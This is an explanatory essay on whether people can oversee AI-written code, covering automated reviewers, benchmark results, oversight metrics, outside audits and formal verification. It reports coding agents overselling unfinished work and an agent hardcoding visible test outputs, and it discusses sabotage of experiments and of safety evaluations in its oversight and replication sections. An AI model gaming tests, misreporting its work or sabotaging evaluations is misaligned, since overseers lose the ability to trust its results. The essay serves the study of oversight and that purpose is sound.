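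The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they did not really fix the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example because they were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the extra passing changes for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably worse than the Claude models.

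METR does not take this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and try again. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also announced that the company had stopped using the benchmark because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training, which would tend to inflate their scores.

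A newer benchmark from the AI company Cognition directly measures whether maintainers would merge a change. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest problems, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). Stronger models have come out since, and the hardest problems are not typical work, so the score is weak evidence about everyday changes. But both benchmarks suggest that tests are a poor substitute for review when the next person has to understand the code.

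Human review is also inconsistent. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, although they rated about 85% of them as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable. One person's approval is weaker evidence than it looks, and a hurried approval is probably weaker still.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a model that reads a proposed change and reports problems. OpenAI built an early one, CriticGPT, to help the people who graded ChatGPT's answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its training. Contractors inserted bugs into code that a model had written and described each bug as if they had just found it, so other critiques of the same code could be compared with a known answer. CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that people rated highly.

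For code with errors that language models had made naturally, people preferred critiques written by a model to human ones in 63% of cases. These model critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But the critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a person to change correct code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

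McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the model. The system generated many critiques of the same code and chose the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human rating + c × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has a predicted rating of 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another has a rating of 1.4 and criticises five. If each criticised passage adds c = 0.1 to the score, the critiques score 2.2 and 1.9, so the system picks the shorter one. Raising c to 0.3 changes the scores to 2.6 and 2.9, so the system picks the longer one, which will probably report more real bugs and more invented ones.

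The right balance depends on how rare faults are. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault.

| | Thorough setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Sound changes flagged by mistake | 96 of 960 | 19 of 960 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 24% | 51% |

On the thorough setting, three out of four warnings are false, and engineers may soon stop reading them. OpenAI's researchers explained in December 2025 that they had accepted that the reviewer in Codex would miss some faults so that engineers would trust its warnings. Unlike CriticGPT, which was given only a question and an answer, this reviewer can search the whole repository and run code to check suspected faults.

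At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can merge. The company ran the reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had already got past engineers and tests, so catching a third of them would be a substantial improvement.

The estimate omits how many false warnings the reviewer would have raised on the same changes, which an overseer would want to know because a correct warning among fifty wrong ones might not have prevented anything. It also omits how the reviewer performs on faults that never caused a noticeable incident, such as a leak of test questions into training data, which would not take a website down.

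### Whether the writer and the reviewer miss the same faults

Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code behind those incidents, and describes Claude as catching mistakes they missed. The estimate may therefore be weak evidence of how well Claude reviews code written by Claude, which is now most of the code.

The thorough reviewer described earlier misses 10 of the 40 faulty changes. If 20 of the 40 are faulty because the writer misread the request, and the reviewer misreads it in the same way, it misses all 20 of these and a quarter of the others, so 25 faulty changes get through instead of 10. A team that had measured the reviewer only on human-written code would not expect this.

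People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their faults had been independent. Language models have more in common than those programmers did. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

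But the overlap between the writer's and reviewer's blind spots is far from complete. CriticGPT found many bugs in code from closely related models, and noticing a fault is often easier than avoiding it. A reviewer also does better with information that the writer did not use, such as the results of running the code on unusual inputs. A company could use another developer's model as a second reviewer, or withhold the writer's explanation so that the reviewer has to interpret the request independently. It could measure the overlap by inserting known faults into both human-written and Claude-written changes. These faults would have to include misunderstandings of the request as well as coding slips.

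### Whether people still understand what they approve

An automated reviewer could find every defect and still leave people knowing less about their own codebase. On the cautious setting, it flags 39 of 1,000 changes. If engineers read only those, no human reads the other 961, and the team loses the kind of shared knowledge that Microsoft's developers got from review.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives some idea of what people lose when they hand work over to AI. In its experiment, developers learned a programming library, some with AI help, and then took a quiz without AI. There were 52 participants, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can recognise that code is wrong and work out why, as a reviewer must.

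Participants who delegated the coding to the AI scored lowest, while those who used it in a more engaged way kept more of what they had learned. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more eager to learn. The same paper describes a 211-participant trial by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite overall result, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Again, those who used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

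Neither experiment tested experienced engineers on a codebase they already knew, and both measured learning over a short period. Still, they suggest the design of a review tool matters. A tool that shows a green tick gives the engineer no reason to read further. It could instead explain what the change does and which modules depend on it, then ask the engineer to predict what would happen on an unusual input. That would take longer than two and a half minutes, so a team might do it only for a random sample of changes and the most important ones.

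### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, Alan Chan and colleagues offer a way to describe the problem as a whole. They define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing outputs for errors. The oversight gap is then:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They distinguish both of these from oversight capacity, which is how much oversight an organisation could achieve with its people, expertise and tools. Suppose the engineer with 120 changes a week would need 40 hours to review them properly, has 20 hours free, and spends 12 of them on review. The gap is 28 hours. The engineer had eight of those hours but used them for something else, and never had the other 20. Hours are a crude unit, since an hour of review is worth more from someone who knows the code.

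Automation can widen or narrow the oversight gap. AI can free up people's time, supply monitoring tools and make fewer errors than people. But it also produces more work to review, may raise the stakes of each decision, and can leave researchers without the detailed knowledge to notice mistakes. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may use the time they save to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

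Two of their 14 proposed metrics are most relevant to code review. The first is how researchers spend their time. Software would classify the activity on each researcher's screen, such as writing code, directing an AI assistant or reviewing its output, and the company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each. This seems feasible, although staff may object to the tracking, and the software cannot record how hard someone is concentrating or what they think about away from the computer. The time shares also need to be compared with output. If an engineer's review time doubles from 5 to 10 hours a week while the number of changes rises eightfold, the metric would show more reviewing even though the engineer spends a quarter as long on each change.

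The second is a retrospective check on how well oversight worked. The company picks AI-generated outputs at random, including code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring a training run. For each one, it records the kind of human review, how much AI helped, which defects people found, when they found them and how serious the defects were. It can then compare defect rates across levels of review. Anthropic's estimate for its automated reviewer is a partial version of this check, limited to bugs that caused incidents.

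Such comparisons can mislead if engineers review the riskiest changes most thoroughly. Suppose 2% of lightly reviewed changes turn out to be faulty, compared with 4% of thoroughly reviewed ones. Thorough review would then appear to do harm. Randomly assigning some changes to thorough review would solve this. A harder problem is that companies can count only the defects they discover. Chan and colleagues note that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, in which case AI-written code would look safer than it is.

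They also propose an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden vulnerabilities in a copy of the company's working environment, then count how many attempts the oversight system catches. If it catches 35 of 50, the detection rate is 70%, and the company knows about the 15 attempts the system missed. The experiment does not show whether a model would try such things without instructions, and the copy may be easier or harder to monitor than the real environment.

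### What outsiders can verify

Most of this information exists only inside the companies. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best indication of how much an outside organisation can establish.

In February, Anthropic argued in its risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and agreed with it only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence in the report, such as internal test results, was not public.

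Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the risk report said AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

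METR then investigated more closely for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share falls below 50% after adjusting for the growth in computing power for experiments. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that the benchmarks cover only work that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

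Readers cannot settle these disputes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and describes where they affected its conclusions. Outsiders can therefore confirm that an independent group looked at the data and see what it concluded, but they have to trust its judgement on whether the data support those conclusions.

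The assessment also concerns the speed of research, which affects how much oversight Anthropic needs. It is much harder to find out how much oversight the company achieves. Useful figures would include the share of merged changes that a person has read, the median time spent on each, and the detection rate for inserted faults. None of these would help a competitor build a better model, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions would not apply. A company might still withhold them to avoid revealing poor oversight, which is why Chan and colleagues rate data on defects as moderately to highly sensitive.

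## The dispute over whether overseers must understand the code

Nobody can read all the code that AI systems now write, so companies have to decide how much of it people need to understand. Some researchers argue that people must understand the code used in AI research, especially safety research. Others think that good tests, automated reviewers and a quick way to undo mistakes make most reading unnecessary. Both sides agree that people don't need to read every line, but that code should be checked in some way before companies run it.

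### What specifications leave out

The argument that overseers must understand the code starts from the fact that a specification, the statement of what a program should do, is almost never complete. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two ways of training a model and report which is more accurate. The request doesn't specify what to do with duplicate documents, whether both methods get the same amount of tuning, or how to score a reply of "probably B". The agent has to decide, and any of these decisions could reverse the result. Programmers often discover such questions only while writing the code, and an agent may settle them without telling anyone.

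The alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguishes crisp tasks, whose results are easy to check, from fuzzy ones. Contest programming is crisp because the contest has an automatic checker. Code for an experiment looks similar, but no automatic checker can verify that it tests what the researcher intended. In *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues cite experiment code as an example of a crisp task, but they accept that tasks that look crisp involve many judgement calls about details.

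An agent's own report is not a reliable way to learn about those judgement calls. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers at Transluce found overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, in 34.7% of coding sessions in the SWE-chat collection and 5.7% of their own organisation's sessions. The difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on the setting. A language model classified the sessions, and people spot-checked its classifications.

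Managers have always given programmers requests just as vague and relied on software they never read. But until recently, at least the programmer knew what choices the code contained.

### What iteration can correct

The usual reply is that people find mistakes by running the code and looking at the results, then fix them. This works only for errors that affect something they measure.

A scoring bug shows the problem. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation asks how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's imperfect answers, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Its main measure is the performance gap recovered:

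PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose that on 1,000 questions the weak model scores 60% and the strong model taught with correct answers scores 80%. Under method A, the strong model taught by the weak one gets 700 questions right, so the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 50%. Under method B it gets 600 right and leaves 200 blank, so the PGR is zero. But the agent has written this scoring script:

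```
answered = [r for r in results if r.answer is not None]
score = sum(r.correct for r in answered) / len(answered)
```

The script divides 600 by 800, so it gives method B a score of 75% and a PGR of 75%. The team adopts a useless method and drops one that works. The automated tests still pass, because they check only that the results load and the score lies between 0 and 1. Further searching for a higher PGR would favour methods that leave more blanks. A reader who knows that a blank should count as a failure could find the fault in the second line.

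Researchers also tend to look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. Suppose ten experiments contain a bug that inflates the result and ten contain a bug that deflates it. If the team finds the bug in 80% of the disappointing cases and 20% of the pleasing ones, eight inflated results and two deflated results survive.

A test that feeds the script 200 blanks and checks for a score of 60% would also catch the bug, without anyone reading the code, but somebody has to think of testing blanks first.

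In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far test results can mislead. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). The agents received a full specification and visible tests of individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. Hidden tests combined the same features. Their measure was the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

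The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was often large. The most quoted result is that the gap grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. That figure describes the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so it is a poor guide to a typical run. The abstract gives the figure as 28 points and does not mention the percentile. Length is also a weak predictor of the gap, explaining about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

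Sparser testing may explain part of the trend. Tasks under 10,000 lines had an average of 53 visible tests and tasks over 25,000 lines had 54, although the longer programs were about nine times as long. The short programs therefore had roughly ten tests per thousand lines, while the long ones had roughly one. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task.

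*SpecBench* supports the argument about iteration better than the argument about incomplete specifications, because its hidden tests require nothing that the specification leaves out. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because of its higher visible score, although anyone who opened the file would probably have noticed the problem within a minute.

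Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, each part of a program worked on its own but the parts did not share the information they needed. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A reader could easily miss this kind of fault because each part looks right, but the hidden tests exposed it without anyone reading the code.

Some of the results are also encouraging for people who would rather not read code. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are well behind those of late 2026. But longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and asking a model to look for exploits in its own work had mixed effects. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents made small graphics-chip programs faster. When the agents criticized their own work after each apparent improvement, the share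 of gains that did not carry over to training a whole model fell from 79% to 59%. On a second benchmark, of scheduling and packing problems, the same method raised the corresponding share from 44% to 65%.

### When an error would surface

Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields, later research or real-world behaviour exposes errors that were missed at first, and researchers can then correct them. They argue that alignment research can't safely rely on this process, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a model with dangerous goals before anyone finds the mistake.

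If the scoring bug were in a shop's recommendation system, sales would probably fall and someone would investigate. In a test of whether a new model conceals its mistakes, the bug could produce a reassuring result that nobody has a reason to question. The first sign of trouble might be the concealment that the test was supposed to detect. And if one model writes the code for ten experiments and mishandles blanks in all of them, the results will agree and look like strong evidence.

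This is the most persuasive argument for understanding the code, but it applies mainly to the programs that test, score and monitor AI systems, because people use their output to decide whether a system is safe. It hardly applies to the code for a settings page. Companies can also release a model in stages, so that they find some errors while the damage is small.

Some advocates would extend the requirement to AI development in general, partly because research could then go no faster than people can understand it. A company with close competitors would probably see that limit as a disadvantage.

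### From reading code to improving checks

Boris Cherny describes automation as a series of steps. From step 3 onwards, people respond to a mistake by asking what information the model was missing and how to supply it next time, rather than whether anyone read the code, so their work shifts to specifications, context and automated checks. Cherny puts Anthropic at step 3 and himself at step 4. He advises teams to use automated review and isolated environments at every step, and to move up only once they have good reason to trust the process.

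The best argument for this approach is that it corrects many mistakes at once. Suppose an agent records times in the local time zone when the rest of the system uses universal time. A reviewer who corrects the line fixes one change, while an engineer who adds a rule to the agent's instructions and an automatic check may prevent the same mistake in the next thousand.

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, argues that asking whether a person read the code is an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. On that team, a second agent reviews each change before anyone proposes it for merging. Other agents then look for bugs, and verifiers vote on those agents' findings. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, though changes to some parts of the codebase always need a person's approval.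 Anthropic's employees use new features before the public does, and the team can quickly switch those features off.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that people can read less of this kind of code without an obvious fall in quality. However, the models may also have improved during those months, so the review process may not account for all of the improvement. The team also reverts only the changes whose faults it notices, so it would not have reverted the scoring script.

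InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. The same is probably true of most large codebases that people wrote. It would be more informative to know whether each important part has at least one person who understands it.

Cherny himself told Fortune (2026) that Claude Code now writes, reviews and security-scans itself, and he answered yes when asked whether the speed of progress worried him. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, expects overseers to be reading AI-written reports on AI-run experiments, with the next report arriving before they have finished the last. This is a critic's projection, but it identifies a weakness in the later steps. To supply what the model was missing, a person must first recognise that something went wrong, which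 is difficult if the only account comes from the system that made the mistake.

### Knowing a component's limits without its workings

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a different reason not to insist on readable internals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pictures advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks instead of a single all-purpose agent. The algorithms inside a service may be opaque, but overseers can know its task, the information it receives and the limits that apply to it. Drexler calls this functional transparency.

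If a translation service receives one document, returns one translation, has no network connection and keeps nothing afterwards, an overseer does not need to understand its weights to know that it cannot email the document to anyone. Restricting the service this way has an advantage over code review, which cannot show how the weights work.

But a component can stay within its limits and still give the wrong answer. The faulty scoring script can only read a file of answers and return a number, but a company could still deploy the wrong model because it trusted that number. Functional transparency therefore protects people better from a component's direct actions than from decisions they make by trusting its output.

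This approach also depends on a complete list of inputs. Layzell's evolved circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers, an input nobody had planned for. The approach works best for narrow tasks. If a service's task is to write the next version of a training program, its output is another program, and someone then has to work out what that program does and what its limits are.

### Compilers, and code written for no human reader

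A more radical view is that source code written for people will disappear. Today's models write tidy functions with sensible names because they learned from human code. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, then learned by playing against themselves and found moves that experts struggle to explain. If developers reward coding models mainly for results, the models' code may become similarly hard to explain. Comments and clear names would no longer be worth the effort, because people would study a program's behaviour through experiments, much as scientists study nature, and ask an AI system to analyse or change the program when something went wrong.

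The first part of this prediction is plausible, since Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only for correct answers made its maths solutions harder to follow. But a game has exact rules for who won, so people can tell that a program is better without understanding its moves, while most software has no such rules. Readable code may also remain useful to the agents themselves, as it was for Codex in OpenAI's million-line repository.

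People who expect to stop reading source code often point to compilers. Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and software works well enough. They argue that AI-written code is another lower layer, and that people will work with English specifications as they now work with source code.

The analogy between compilers and AI agents fails because a request to an agent specifies a program less precisely than source code does. The programming language defines what a line such as `total = price * quantity` means, and every correct compiler must preserve that meaning. "Add a discount for regular customers" leaves open how large the discount is and who counts as regular. A company that lost its machine code could compile the source again and get a program that does the same thing, but if it lost the source and had only its requests to the agent, it would probably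 get a different program. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt ten more times, it almost never reproduced the original program.

Compilers have also earned trust through decades of use. Many thousands of programs pass through the same compiler, so someone is likely to run into any fault and report it. Even so, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported in 2011 that they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs by feeding randomly generated programs to C compilers. A program that an agent wrote yesterday for one team has no comparable record of use.

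The C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote is a good test of how far a precise specification helps. Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own tests, which had not been used to develop it. It passed 97.8% of the tests of individual features and 83.3% of the hidden tests. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. For example, it accepted a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite used to develop it checked that valid programs ran correctly, but not that invalid ones produced errors. The agents had therefore repeated the pattern of the scoring bug on a task with one of the most detailed specifications in computing. However, independent tests revealed the fault without anyone having to read the compiler.

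### Proof without understanding

Formal verification offers the strongest argument against a general duty to understand, because a person can be certain of a result without knowing why it is true. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of calculating a single number from a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

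determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with n rows, each formula has n! terms, or about 2.4 billion billion when n is 20. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only about n³ operations. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n.

Both proofs come with Lean versions. Someone who trusts the checker and has read the formal statement can accept the result the day it is released, while complexity theorists may take months or years to understand the ideas behind it. People could likewise be certain of the Riemann hypothesis before understanding its Lean-checked proof, which was released three days earlier.

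A result can be easy to check and still take separate work to understand. The Jacobian conjecture was that every map built from polynomials has an inverse built from polynomials if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. In two dimensions, this determinant measures how much the map stretches area near each point. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse takes (x, y) to (x, y − x²).

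By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, which rules out an inverse. Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely quick and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example. He nevertheless wrote a separate post to make sense of it, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

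An overseer could often rely on a checked proof without understanding it, provided the theorem states exactly what the overseer wants to know. But most AI research code has no such theorem. It is possible to prove that a filter removes exact copies of the test questions. Proving that it removes the test questions in every form is harder, because a paraphrase or translation could also give away an answer, and nobody has an exact definition of a paraphrase. The claim that a training method makes models more honest is about the trained models, so it needs experiments. The Gödel machine's requirement for proof faces the same difficulty.

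Some parts of the code can be specified precisely. For example, the specification for the scoring script could be that the score equals the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Trying to prove that the script meets this specification would have exposed the bug. But someone would still have had to decide that blanks count as questions, and a good reader of the code would make the same judgement.

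Verification helps most when the statement being verified is much shorter than the code. It would save an overseer almost no time on a two-line script, but it could save days on a heavily optimised 3,000-line routine if the statement were that the routine returns the same results as a simple 20-line version, within a stated rounding error.

### Whether code matters when weights determine behaviour

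Another objection, which is correct, is that even a full understanding of the training code cannot show that a model is safe, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights.

The code still matters because it produces most of the evidence about the weights. Suppose an evaluation meant to test a new model uses 500 questions and detects no deceptive answers. If the questions are representative and the marking is right, the true rate of deception on such questions is probably below about 0.6%. But if a settings file still points to the previous model, the evaluation didn't test the new one. An overseer who understands the evaluation code knows which model ran, what it was asked and what the script counted as deceptive.

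Independent replication can replace some of the overseers' understanding of the code. A second team could write its own evaluation without seeing the first, and a different result would show that at least one evaluation is faulty. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the same model had written both, so the second team should use a different developer's model or write the central scoring code by hand.

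Replication may also protect against deliberate sabotage better than reading the code does. A model trying to get a dangerous successor through its safety tests could exploit the same gaps that now let accidental errors through, and could disguise the fault as an ordinary mistake. A reader might miss a fault designed to be missed, but to defeat replication the saboteur would also have to corrupt the second team's evaluation to give the same result.
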